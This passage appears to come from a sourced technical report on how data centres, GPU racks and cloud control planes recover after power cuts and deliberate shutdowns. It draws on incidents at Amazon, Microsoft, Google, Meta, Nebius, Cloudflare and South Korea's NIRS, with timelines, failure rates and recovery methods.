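The two worst failures, the dead drive and the drive that lost nearly a third of its data, work out to about one in every 1,700 power cuts. At that rate, a power cut to a site with 100,000 drives would ruin nearly 60 of them. The estimate is very rough, because it rests on two failures among old drives that the team had deliberately overworked.

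Earlier tests had cut the power within microseconds, but a computer's power supply drains more gradually. *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives* (Ahmadian, Taheri and colleagues, 2018), a later study that is also now dated, let the supply drain as it would in a data centre. It tested six drives of three models, released in 2013 and 2015 where the date is known. The drives dropped out after about 40 milliseconds. Some writes were lost even though the drive had reported them complete as much as 700 milliseconds before the cut, so a bank's database might already have told a customer that a payment had gone through.

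Keeping copies on other servers protects against this when one server fails, but much less when every server holding a copy loses power at once, as happened to the volumes that took longest to recover in Dublin. Such findings increased interest in power-loss protection, according to the survey *On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (2025). Neither laboratory study tested current-generation drives, so the failure rates they found should not be applied to a data centre built today.

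### Data that never came back

Amazon published a figure for permanent loss for only one of the five failures, Sydney. Fewer than 0.01% of the zone's disk volumes could not be recovered, because hard drives had failed on both of the servers that held their copies. At that time AWS expected to lose 0.1% to 0.2% of volumes in an ordinary year, so a loss of 0.01% in one night would equal about three to five weeks of expected losses.

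That figure also implies that probably no more than about 1% of Sydney's affected storage servers were beyond repair. If a share q of the servers loses its data, and servers fail at random, the chance that a volume loses both copies is q². Setting q² to 0.01% gives a q of 1%. Failures in a real data centre tend to cluster, for example among servers of the same age, so fewer failed servers would cause the same loss of volumes. This estimate covers only the servers still lost after several hours of manual repair.

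AWS gave no comparable figure for the 2021 or 2022 failures. In Ohio it told affected customers privately if it could not recover their machines. Customers with a recent backup could recreate the volume and lose only what had changed since, while those with no backup could lose everything on it.

Physical destruction has caused much larger losses than any of these. Drones struck one of Amazon's zones in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and in September Amazon said that it could not restore data held only in that zone (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

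### Racks of liquid-cooled AI chips

None of the accounts above covers liquid-cooled GPU racks, and it is unclear whether any operator has published the share of these racks that fail to restart after a sudden power loss. The figures from Sydney and the SSD tests are for other equipment, and there is no sound way to estimate a failure rate for GPU racks from them.

The overheating at an Amazon data centre in Virginia in May 2026 shows how cooling can control the pace of a restart. According to status messages reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), servers shut themselves down to protect their hardware when temperatures rose too high. Amazon restored power to some of them after about five hours. It then brought racks back in phases as cooling became available, and the cooling plant regained its earlier capacity only after 21 and a half hours. When AWS closed the incident,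 nearly 28 hours after the trouble began, a small number of machines and volumes were still impaired. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost core functions for more than five hours, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*.

AWS doesn't say whether GPU racks were affected or whether the data centre used liquid cooling. Its machine-learning service, SageMaker, was among the services still impaired when ITPro published its article, but SageMaker also runs on ordinary servers.

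A liquid-cooled rack passes coolant through metal plates that sit directly on the chips, because air cannot remove heat fast enough from chips packed so closely together. The plates hold little liquid, so if the pumps stop while the chips are still running on batteries, the chips heat up within seconds and have to slow down or switch off. If the pumps and chips lose power together, overheating is less likely because the chips stop producing heat almost at once.

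When restarting a liquid-cooled hall, operators have to check the coolant pipes for leaks and trapped air, which they don't need to do in an air-cooled hall. Changes in pressure and temperature could cause connectors to leak. Engineers have good reasons to expect these problems, but those reasons don't show how often they occur. NVIDIA advises removing power fully during ordinary restarts, which suggests that it expects its racks to survive being switched off. But that advice covers racks that operators have already shut down in an orderly way, which is gentler than an abrupt shutdown under full load.

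The missing failure rate matters because a rack has so many parts that must all work. NVIDIA's largest common rack design links 72 GPUs. If each GPU, with the components that serve it, has a chance p of failing to restart, the share of racks with at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^72

A site with 10,000 GPUs has about 139 such racks. If p is 0.01%, about one rack will need repair. At 0.1%, about ten will, and at 1%, about 72, or half the site. Fewer racks than this may stay out of use, because operators can sometimes run a rack with a part missing and some faults clear when a technician reseats a cable. An owner who had to cut the power today would have little published evidence on how many spare parts and technicians to have ready.

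## Shutdowns carried out on purpose in Sydney, Daejeon and the Netherlands

Operators have switched off large numbers of working computers on purpose, usually because the cooling had failed and the machines were about to overheat. Microsoft did so in Sydney in August 2023, the South Korean government in Daejeon in September 2025 and Google in the Netherlands in July 2026. An orderly shutdown should avoid most of the storage repairs needed after a power cut, but all three sites took far longer to restart than to switch off, and there is little sign that they restarted faster than they would have after one.

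### Two data halls in Sydney

At 08:41 UTC on 30 August 2023 (6:41 p.m. in Sydney), lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from one of the zones in Microsoft's Australia East region, and the voltage dipped. According to a summary of Microsoft's final review in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, the dip put 20 chillers into a fault state, and 13 did not restart automatically. Technicians went from building to building, restarting the chillers on the roofs one at a time. When they reached the last five, which served two adjacent data halls, the water in the cooling loop was so warm that a safety mechanism blocked the restart.

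As the halls heated up, some equipment switched itself off, and customers began to lose service at about 10:30. At 11:34 staff began remotely shutting down everything still running there. With the computers off, the water cooled enough for the chillers to start at 12:12. The halls were back at normal temperature by 13:30, all the equipment had power by 15:10 and the vast majority of services had recovered by 22:40. The last services took until 20:00 on 3 September.

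Shutting the halls down let the cooling restart within 38 minutes. An earlier shutdown would probably have done the same with less heat damage, but the technicians on the roof were still trying to keep the halls running.

The damage was mostly to storage. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports Microsoft's preliminary finding that heat damaged hardware in some of the seven affected storage clusters. Microsoft's diagnostic tools could not examine servers that were offline, so technicians removed components and put them back one at a time to find the part that kept each server from booting. They replaced several parts, then temporarily refitted some of the faulty ones to recover the remaining data. An automated tool made matters worse by acting on out-of-date requests and marking some healthy servers as unhealthy.

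Some large customers, including Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar, lost service completely. According to the article, so many storage servers were shut down or damaged that every copy of some data was offline at once. An orderly shutdown protects the copies, but if they are all in the halls being switched off, the data becomes unavailable, as it would in a power cut. A group of servers hosting more than 250,000 databases also failed during the recovery. Microsoft had no well-tested tool for moving databases out of a group that was already failing, and this soon became the largest obstacle to restoring service.

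Published durations for the Sydney outage range from about 12 hours to more than four days. The shortest runs from 10:30, when customers were first affected, to 22:40. Counting from the voltage dip gives 14 hours. Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney* gives the duration as "up to 46 hours", which matches the dates in Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*, from 6:41 p.m. on 30 August to 4:40 p.m. on 1 September, local time. The final review gives an end date of 3 September, which makes the outage about four and a half days long.

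The start time is also unclear. Instaclustr's *Azure outage* (2023) reproduces a notice Microsoft posted during the incident, which gives the start as 08:30, before the voltage dipped. Global-Roam, an Australian software company, noticed the first effects at about 10:40 UTC, two hours after the dip (*Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023), which gives the local time). For a customer like Global-Roam, there was no outage during the two hours when the chillers were off but the computers were still running.

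### The undamaged systems in Daejeon

On the evening of 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service (NIRS) in Daejeon, which houses much of the South Korean government's computing. The fire destroyed one computer hall, and NIRS later switched off the systems in the rest of the building.

The government first counted 647 systems at the site. The fire had directly damaged 96 of them, and the other 551 were off as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. The total rose to 709 on 9 October because NIRS had restored the internal management system that held an accurate list, The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reports. The new total was not broken down into damaged and undamaged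 systems, so staff had switched off between 551 and 613 undamaged systems, depending on how many of the 62 added systems the fire had damaged. NIRS had shut down the building without a reliable list of what was running in it, which made planning the restart harder.

The interior ministry announced the decision without saying who made it. "We proactively shut them down," Vice Minister Kim Min-jae told reporters the next day, explaining that the fire had disrupted the air conditioning and that server temperatures might rise quickly (The Asia Business Daily, *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*). *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), gives the official timeline. The fire began at about 20:15, and staff cut power to the burning hall at 23:02. They shut down all the other systems between 02:50 and 06:20, so the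 general shutdown began about six and a half hours after the fire started and took three and a half hours.

The national audit board later found that staff should have acted sooner. The centre's manual told them to cut power to the computer hall and lay out waterproof sheets before firefighters arrived, but they did neither and asked the firefighters to hold back water (Financial News, *BAI*, 2026). Firefighters began spraying at 23:13, eleven minutes after the power to the hall went off (Herald Business, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재…”*, 2026). Staff were worried about damaging the computer network. They may also not have known the procedure, because the manual for battery fires was stored on one official's PC and nobody had distributed it (김, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*).

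Cooling returned to the six halls on the lower floors at 05:30 on 28 September, and the network and security equipment was back on at 11:25. Staff began restarting systems at 20:00. In The Korea Daily's *Operations remain halted for 647 government systems after data center fire*, an official named Lee explains that even unaffected equipment "cannot simply be powered back on" because the systems depend on a set sequence and on connections between agencies, and staff had to check each system on site.

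No published count tracks the undamaged systems separately, but the overall totals give a minimum for how many were still off. The totals come from The Asia Business Daily's *47 out of 647 systems restored* for 29 September, its *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire... Recovery Rate at 33.6%* for 11 October and w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) for 23 October. The last column subtracts each total from the 551 undamaged systems, as if every system restored by then had been undamaged.

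| Date in 2025 | Systems back | Undamaged systems still off, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 47 | 504 |
| 9 October | 193 | 358 |
| 11 October | 238 | 313 |
| 23 October | About 450 | About 100 |
| 14 November | 693 | 0 |
| 30 December | 709 | 0 |

Two weeks after the shutdown, more than half of the undamaged systems were still off. The last of them returned between 23 October and 14 November, or roughly four to seven weeks after staff switched them off. (The 16 systems that came back only in December had moved to a centre in Daegu, and probably came from the worst-damaged halls.)

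The shutdown itself explains little of this delay. Dust had reached halls near the fire, and one of them did not get its power back until 11 October, after cleaning. According to Financial News, NIRS also had no target recovery times and began with the worst-damaged rooms. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and ten of those took more than four. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster-recovery system to fall back on, and NIRS used just seven of those.

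The permanent losses described in the audit came from the fire rather than the switch-off. Herald Business reports that NIRS lost the interior ministry's shared drive and a fire-service database because it had left them out of its backups. The audit board put the total damage at 351.1 billion won. Buildings, equipment and other direct losses account for 101.7 billion won, and the rest covers lost records, officials' lost working time and citizens' wasted time. NIRS had earlier estimated 59.7 billion won, which The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) converts to $44.4 million. At the same rate, the board's figure is about $261 million. The board did not calculate how much of the damage came from switching off undamaged systems.

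### One data hall in the Netherlands

Google rents space in a third-party data centre in the Netherlands for three specialised services. VMware Engine gives each customer a private cloud running VMware's software, Bare Metal Solution rents out whole physical servers, and NetApp Volumes provides shared storage. At 16:24 on 15 July 2026 (all times here are Pacific, nine hours behind the Netherlands), a three-millisecond drop in the utility's voltage knocked the chiller controller offline, and the chilled-water pumps stopped. Construction work had made the backup cooling unavailable. Google Cloud (2026) published a timeline for each service.

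Google's engineers learned at 17:44 that the hall was getting hotter. The temperature passed the safe limit at 18:29, when it reached 44°C, and the engineers began shutting down the VMware servers and network at 19:00. They had switched off every device they could reach by 19:55. The cooling recovered at 21:05, but the facility's operator did not tell Google until 21:24. All the VMware customers' systems were healthy again at 02:36.

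Much of the storage was already off when the order came. All six NetApp storage clusters had shut down automatically because of the heat at 17:32, almost an hour and a half earlier, and four storage nodes serving the rented physical servers had failed at 18:37. That evening Google told customers that it had shut the clusters down "proactively", but its final report describes them as having failed and shut down automatically.

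Customers had little chance to prepare either. In a notice at 20:30, Google recommended that they shut down their own virtual machines to make recovery safer, but by then it had finished switching off every server it could reach. Even an orderly shutdown by the operator can be abrupt for a customer whose database is running on one of the servers.

Google gave several durations for this outage. The heading of its status page lists it as 16:57 to 05:25, about 12 and a half hours. Google also put the total at 14 hours and 55 minutes, from when the first service was affected (16:39) to when the last one recovered (07:34), but no single service was down for that long. Its preliminary report gives 8 hours and 31 minutes for NetApp Volumes, 9 hours and 24 minutes for VMware Engine and 12 hours and 57 minutes for Bare Metal Solution.

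The final report changed some of these times but not the total. It lists the NetApp clusters as recovering at 23:55 instead of 01:10, and the last rented physical servers at 08:42 instead of 07:34. Counted to 08:42, the outage lasted just over 16 hours. w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone* (2026) reports that the whole location "went dark" for the original total of 14 hours and 55 minutes, although Google lists only three services as affected. The outage affected 24 private clouds belonging to 20 customers, and nine customers of Bare Metal Solution.

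### Deciding, switching off and restoring

The table divides each case into the same stages. Cooling counts as restored when the halls had returned to normal temperature or, in Daejeon, when the air conditioning in the lower halls was working.

| Stage | Sydney | Daejeon | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fault to start of shutdown | 2 h 53 min | 6 h 35 min | 2 h 36 min |
| Switching off | Not published | 3 h 30 min | 55 min |
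| Start of shutdown to cooling back | 1 h 56 min | 26 h 40 min | 2 h 5 min |
| Cooling back to most service | 9 h 10 min | 47 days (693 of 709 systems) | 5 h 31 min (VMware Engine) |
| Cooling back to last service | 4 days 6 h | 93 days | 11 h 37 min |

The first row includes more than the time spent deciding. In Sydney and the Netherlands, staff or the facility's operator spent part of it trying to restore the cooling, and in Daejeon firefighters were still fighting the fire when the shutdown began. Google regards its own trigger as too slow, since it now plans to start such shutdowns automatically when a hall heats up quickly. Reaching the decision to switch off took about three times as long as switching off in the Netherlands and nearly twice as long in Daejeon.

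The deliberate shutdowns were not followed by faster restarts than the abrupt ones. In the Netherlands, 24 private clouds took 5 hours and 31 minutes to recover after cooling returned. In London, where a whole zone lost power without warning, Google had 99.5% of customers' virtual machines healthy 4 hours and 48 minutes after power returned to the halls. Amazon's customers in Ohio had most of their machines back within half an hour of a sudden power cut, though that failure affected only part of a building.

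One reason may be that saving data in advance shortens only one stage of the restart. In the Netherlands, all six NetApp clusters had shut down automatically in the heat, yet they recovered within two hours of the start of work on them. Restoring the VMware network alone took more than two and a half hours. In London, by contrast, the longest stage was repairing storage that had not shut down cleanly.

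It is also hard to tell whether orderly shutdowns are safer. Google mentions no lost customer data in the Netherlands, but it mentions no permanently lost disks in London either. Sydney's storage needed replacement parts, most likely because of heat, but outsiders cannot tell which parts failed while hot and which would have failed at any restart.

Heat and smoke had damaged equipment in all three cases before the shutdown order, and no operator had a similar hall that lost power suddenly on the same day for comparison. The cases therefore can't show how quickly a healthy site would recover from an orderly shutdown. It would probably recover faster, because a company told to stop its AI work would start with working cooling, undamaged storage and no fire. The cases also provide little evidence about very large GPU clusters.

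### The people a restart needs

Some steps in these restarts had to be done on site, and the number of people available limited how fast they could go. In its preliminary review, Microsoft said its night team in Sydney was too small to restart the chillers in time and its emergency procedure was slow for a fault affecting so much equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft temporarily increased the team from three people to seven.

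In its final review, Microsoft corrected the figure of three, which had counted only the staff able to reset chillers. Other staff were in the building and the operations centre. Microsoft also argued that three would have been enough if they had started with the halls that had the heaviest computing load, and it has since changed its procedure to do that. The argument is plausible, since eight of the 13 chillers restarted and a different order might have spared the two halls. But a larger team working on several roofs at once would have depended less on choosing the right order, and Microsoft had an interest in showing that its staffing was adequate.

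There is no standard staffing level. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute says that the right number depends on each site's equipment, emergency tasks and maintenance work, and that he could not judge whether three or seven was enough without doing the calculation. John Booth, a data-centre consultant, says that three is usual for a night shift and that many operators rely on contractors who promise to arrive within four hours. That is too long for a site whose cooling has failed. In Sydney the halls went from normal running to a full shutdown in under three hours.

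The restart in the Netherlands had to wait for one technician. Engineers normally control servers and switches over the network, which was off. Data centres have console servers as a fallback. These are small devices wired directly to the control ports of other equipment, so that engineers elsewhere can reach machines whose normal connection is down. After the shutdown, someone also had to restart the console servers on site. Google does not say why, but they had presumably shut down or failed in the heat along with everything else.

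At 21:56, Google's engineers began restarting the network devices they could still reach. The technician arrived at 22:40, more than an hour and a half after the cooling recovered, and had the console servers working by 23:10. The rest of the network was working by 00:33. Waiting for the console servers probably delayed the restart by no more than about an hour and a quarter, since work on the reachable devices continued in the meantime. A technician already on site could have prevented most of that delay. Console servers use little power, so it would be cheap to keep them running through a planned shutdown, with their own power supply and some cooling.

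Bare Metal Solution had the fewest customers and the slowest recovery. Google restarted servers for nine customers, the first at 23:23 and the last at 06:32, more than seven hours later. It now plans to change how it classifies such incidents so that more staff are available during them, which suggests that it was short of staff that night rather than equipment.

In Daejeon the shortage was partly organisational. NIRS ran the machines, but each ministry ran its own software on them, so restarting a system took staff from both. About 300 officials and some 1,000 contractors worked at NIRS, and a former employee told the National AI Strategy Committee that it struggled to hire skilled people on government pay. The government later set aside 12.8 billion won for recovery labour, about half for NIRS and half for the ministries. One employee told the committee that restoring data by hand from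 backups and buying new equipment had taken much of the time.

Practice could shorten some of this work, but realistic practice requires stopping the service. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-owned company that runs South Korea's nuclear plants, cuts all power to its headquarters without notice to rehearse its recovery. It told the committee that such drills depend on the head of the organisation accepting the interruption. The committee wants every government body with a recovery site to hold realistic drills at least once a year.

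South Korea's government plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030, and in October 2026 it announced that its most important systems should recover within one hour of a disaster (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). The committee's design runs those systems at two sites at once, so that one can carry on when the other stops. That would keep services going through a shutdown like Daejeon's, but it would not make the stopped building restart any faster.

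## Restarting the software that runs a cloud region

The need to restart systems in order slowed the recovery in Daejeon, and it is a larger problem in a cloud region. The region's data centres share a control plane, and if they all stop together, no surviving zone can take over the work or help restart the others. Cold starts of whole regions are rare, but several large failures have required engineers to carry out parts of one.

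### Loops, empty caches and retries

Meta's engineering post *lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) describes a circular dependency. Software called Twine places and starts every service in a Meta region, but Twine itself consists of services, including a scheduler and an allocator. These must be running before anything else in the region can start, but Twine can't start them in the usual way because it isn't running yet. A region is also 50 to 60 times the size of the group that Meta normally plans to lose at once, and restarting it requires millions of services to find one another.

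Meta found a similar loop in its shutdown procedure. When a region is about to lose power, Twine's services send software a signal to stop. The signal also reached Twine's own control services, which stopped before they had finished shutting everything else down. Meta now lets those services ignore power-related shutdown signals. Any operator that uses its control plane for an orderly shutdown has to plan for the same problem.

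After a cold start, caches are also empty. A cache is a fast store of recently fetched or computed results, and operators size their systems on the assumption that it will answer most requests. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, measured the effect of losing the cache on an AI server. The server normally stores its processing of each conversation so that it only has to read the newest text at each turn. For a typical mid-session turn, reading takes about 0.15 seconds with the cache and 2 seconds without it.

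They ran the server in pairs of tests with identical arrivals, except that one test in each pair received five minutes of extra sessions. In nine of the 12 pairs, the server failed to recover only in the test with the extra sessions. The share of text it could take from the cache fell from about 95% to 10%, it completed less than half as much work, and its backlog grew until the test ended more than an hour later. Without cached text, each session took about 78 seconds of machine time, so the server could finish at most about 0.013 sessions a second. New sessions were arriving at 0.035 a second, a rate it had handled easily before.

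Emptying the cache of a busy server, which is closer to what a restart does, left one of five servers stuck in this way. All three servers tested with a different serving program recovered. An empty cache can therefore cause collapse but doesn't always. The tests, reported in a preprint, used single chips and mostly a small model, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to a large service.

Retries can trap a server in the same way. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by AWS researchers, describes a simulated server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and then try again, up to three times. A spike to 20 requests a second, lasting 200 seconds, fills the queue to about 100 requests. Each new request then waits about ten seconds, so its client tries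 again while the first request is still in the queue, and the server spends its time on requests that nobody is waiting for. In the worst case, each request is sent four times, which raises the load from 9.5 requests a second to 38.

Ten minutes after the spike ended, the queue was still full, although demand had returned to normal. Cutting new requests by only 16%, to 8 a second, cleared it quickly because this raised the server's spare capacity from 0.5 requests a second to 2.

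Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that sustains itself. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in published incidents only drastic steps, such as restarting the system or cutting off communication, have stopped one in progress. A cold start creates both conditions for such a failure, because the caches are empty and every client has been retrying for hours.

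### Facebook's disconnected data centres, October 2021

On 4 October 2021 a maintenance command cut the links between all of Facebook's data centres and the internet. The servers kept their power, but Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for more than six hours.

Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies. Many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working because they relied on the company's DNS, which translates names into network addresses. Facebook (2021) sent engineers to the buildings, but its own security slowed them down because the sites are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even in person. The company doesn't say how much of the six hours this took.

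After repairing the network, Facebook's engineers raised the load gradually instead of switching every service back on at once. Individual data centres were drawing tens of megawatts less than usual because their servers had no work, and Facebook feared that suddenly reversing the drop could endanger everything from electrical systems to caches. This danger differs from the inrush current that flows when equipment is switched on, because these servers had been on all along. A software halt would leave an AI site in a similar state, with its chips powered but idle, and restarting every job together could raise its power use just as sharply.

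Facebook credits the smooth return of its services to earlier drills, called storms, in which engineers deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never rehearsed losing the network that links all the data centres, so the drills probably helped more with managing the returning load than with getting into the buildings.

Monitoring recovered less smoothly. According to @Scale's *Overview of Monitoring at Meta*, an article from an engineering conference, some monitoring systems faced four to ten times their usual daily peak load once the network returned, as tens of thousands of engineers checked on their systems and thousands of disconnected systems came back online. Monitoring worked poorly for several hours, while engineers needed it to guide the recovery.

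### Amazon's server manager in Virginia, October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's address-updating software made DynamoDB unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database in which many of Amazon's own services keep their records. The database was reachable again after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but customers could not launch new machines normally until the following afternoon.

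AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the delay to the software that manages the region's physical servers. This software holds a lease on each server, which records that the server is under its control, and renews the lease every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Customers' existing machines kept running, but Amazon could not place new ones on a server without a lease. Customers who tried to launch machines received errors about insufficient capacity, although the physical servers were there.

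When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the manager began to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. As a hypothetical example, if the manager could process 100 attempts a second and each timed out after five minutes, it could complete 30,000 before the rest timed out. After that, it would be working on attempts that could no longer succeed. AWS calls this state, in which the manager kept working but made no progress, congestive collapse.

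Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, its engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. Each restart emptied a queue of expired attempts, and the limits kept new requests from filling it again. Within 74 minutes, the manager had leases on every server.

A second backlog then appeared in the system that distributes the network settings each new machine needs before it can communicate. That system had hours of delayed changes to work through. Customers could launch machines again, but many of those machines had no working connection.

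| Phase | Time (Pacific) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Database unreachable | 11:48 p.m.–2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min |
| Server manager stuck | 2:25–4:14 a.m. | 1 h 49 min |
| Limits on new work, selective restarts | 4:14–5:28 a.m. | 1 h 14 min |
| Network settings catch up | 5:28–10:36 a.m. | 5 h 8 min |
| Limits stay on while demand settles | 10:36–11:23 a.m. | 47 min |
| Engineers lift the limits | 11:23 a.m.–1:50 p.m. | 2 h 27 min |

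The whole sequence in Virginia took 14 hours and 2 minutes, and 81% of that time came after the database was back. The share was similar in the London outage, where 78% of the time came after power returned, although no server in Virginia had lost power. The length of the database failure probably mattered a great deal, because far fewer leases would have expired in a few minutes. Stopping a control plane for hours could leave a similar backlog even if nothing was damaged.

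Automatic safeguards made the recovery worse. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, test each machine and remove any that fail. They were testing new machines whose network settings had not arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed. The extra work slowed the testing system and triggered automatic failovers that removed working capacity from service. Engineers switched the failovers off at 9:36 a.m. and turned them back on at 2:09 p.m., after customers could launch machines normally.

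Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, waited much longer. Redshift replaces machines whose credentials have expired, and for most of the day it could not launch the replacements. Staff restored the last affected clusters at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 14 hours after launches had returned to normal.

### Google's dependency layers in Oregon, August 2026

On 20 August 2026, scheduled work on fibre-optic cables reduced the network capacity between Google's data centres in its us-west1 region, in Oregon, and automatic rerouting failed to spread the traffic over the remaining links. Database and metadata systems that Google's other products depend on were delayed, and the delays spread to more than 20 of those products. Engineers moved work out of the congested area, restored the links and then let traffic back in through a series of checks, much as they would in London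 two months later.

Google Cloud (2026) describes a "three-phase recovery dictated by platform dependency layers". It doesn't name the phases, but its account covers three kinds of work:

- Live requests returned first, and by 10:22 a.m. Pacific time Google's core services were answering them normally.
- Services that process queued work, such as its messaging and software-building tools, stopped returning errors at once but ran slowly until they had cleared the jobs that had piled up.
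- Some long-running operations had stopped halfway and still held locks, which reserve a resource so that no other operation can change it. Google's systems had to release the locks and reconcile conflicting records before customers could reliably create machines in one zone or new storage in its Filestore service.

The clearing of queues and the release of locks overlapped, and Google doesn't say when either ended. Its stated outage of 2 hours and 22 minutes, from 8:00 to 10:22, covers only the return of live requests. The heading of its status page lists 8:40 to 12:20, but Google was still working to recover some products at 12:21. Nothing lost power that day. A full cold start would also have required storage repairs and a restart of the control plane before any of the phases above.

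### Repeated power cuts at Nebius, March 2026

Nebius, a company that rents out computers for AI work, lost power to part of its us-central1 region on 10 March 2026. Planned electrical maintenance went wrong, and switches that should have moved racks to another supply failed. The affected racks carried the region's networking and the control software that its other services shared.

From 15:18 UTC, no customer's machine in the region could communicate with the outside world. Power returned to some servers before the control software was working, and they could not restart their jobs without it. Staff found this at 16:26 and had restored the main network by 17:04. At 18:44 the only repairs left were to services and machines that needed manual work.

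The electrical work then resumed. Short power cuts at 19:53, 20:54 and 22:37 took some recovered services down again, and the maintenance stopped for the night at 23:05. The last customers recovered at 00:50, 9 hours and 32 minutes after the first failure, although the widest disruption had lasted only 1 hour and 46 minutes.

Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* attributes part of this delay to the company's own methods. Teams tried to restore many services in parallel instead of following one sequence for the region, starting with the services that others needed. A team repairing a storage service, for example, can achieve little while the network beneath it is down. Nebius now plans to stop electrical work after any unexpected interruption until someone approves resuming it, and to run regular drills with a set order and target times. The post-mortem doesn't report how many racks failed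 or whether any customer lost training progress.

### Shortening a cold start

Operators can look for dependency loops before a failure. Meta does this with BellJar, which tests whether a critical service can start when nearly all of the company's other services are broken, according to a talk by its engineers at @Scale. A service that fails the test depends on something that might also be missing after a power cut. Meta (2022) argues that theory and design documents alone cannot show whether such loops exist. The company runs the tests whenever engineers change the software, and it keeps a recovery kit that can start Twine by hand if the tests miss a loop.

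Rate limits are the usual defence against retries. Under one such rule, exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failed attempt, so it sends fewer retries while the service is overloaded. Backoff prevented the retry storm in the model built by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, but answering original requests before retries worked better because it avoided the extra waiting. Backoff can also fail during an overload. On 7 December 2021, two weeks before the Virginia power failure described earlier, a surge of connections overloaded Amazon's internal network. AWS (2021) found that a software fault had kept clients from backing off properly. The code had run for many years without showing the problem.

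Limiting new work may not be enough if a system has already accepted too much. When Huang and Liu tried to rescue collapsed AI servers by restricting new sessions, only two of eight recovered, and those took more than 20 minutes. Pausing some running sessions until the cache could hold the rest rescued every server within six minutes. Choosing what to pause or drop also takes preparation. Since 2021, Meta has ranked requests to its monitoring systems, putting those from people and from its most critical software first. In an emergency, dropping the least important automated requests can cut the total by more than half.

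Engineers also need access that doesn't depend on the system they are repairing. In the December 2021 failure, Amazon's monitoring and its tools for installing software changes ran on the congested network. Its engineers had to work from logs, and the network took almost seven hours to recover fully. Facebook had an emergency network, but it failed along with the main one. Independent access also has drawbacks. In its own account, Facebook defended its strict security, arguing that better protection every day is worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. Meta later considered placing some monitoring with an outside company but decided against it, because a full copy would have cost too much and engineers would have had to use unfamiliar tools in a crisis.

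Of the restart drills that companies have described, Meta's are the most demanding. After trials in regions that had not yet opened and in its smallest working ones, Meta cut power without warning to large production regions that held storage, data-analysis and AI work. It decided beforehand to accept brief errors and a limited number of failed racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to the buildings or lasting effects on other regions. The drills have so far tested mainly storage and databases, and Meta is still preparing to try them on regions that serve live users. Amazon and Google would find such a drill harder to arrange, because cutting power to a region would stop their customers' machines.

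Amazon's remedy after its October 2025 outage was narrower. It is adding tests of how the server manager recovers at scale, which suggests that its earlier tests covered normal running at that scale but not recovery.

### The nearest thing to a timed cold start

No cloud provider appears to have published timings for a cold start of an entire region. The closest published case is a single large data centre in Oregon that lost power in November 2023 and again in March 2024. Cloudflare, an internet-services company, uses it for its control plane and data analysis.

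*Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) describes the first restart. The power supply was stable again at 22:48 UTC on 2 November, but Cloudflare's staff had worked all day, and Prince, the chief executive, sent most of them to rest until morning. The power had probably failed several times, and staff did not know what state the servers were in, so they rebuilt the whole site from the beginning. They started the network equipment and then spent three hours rebuilding the servers that hold the settings for all the others. Each of the thousands of remaining servers took between ten minutes and two hours to rebuild. Staff could rebuild many at once, but some servers had to wait for others.

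Cloudflare had tested the loss of each of its other two data centres in the area, but never the complete loss of the one that failed. It therefore missed several dependencies, and some services that should have survived went down. When engineers moved services to a backup site in Europe, a rush of repeated requests overwhelmed those services until the engineers set rate limits.

In March 2024 the same building lost power again. The cold start took roughly 10 hours, compared with roughly 72 hours in 2023, according to *Major data center power failure (again)* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman. The main control services recovered within seven minutes because Cloudflare had prepared its other data centres to take over and had rehearsed losing the building a month earlier.

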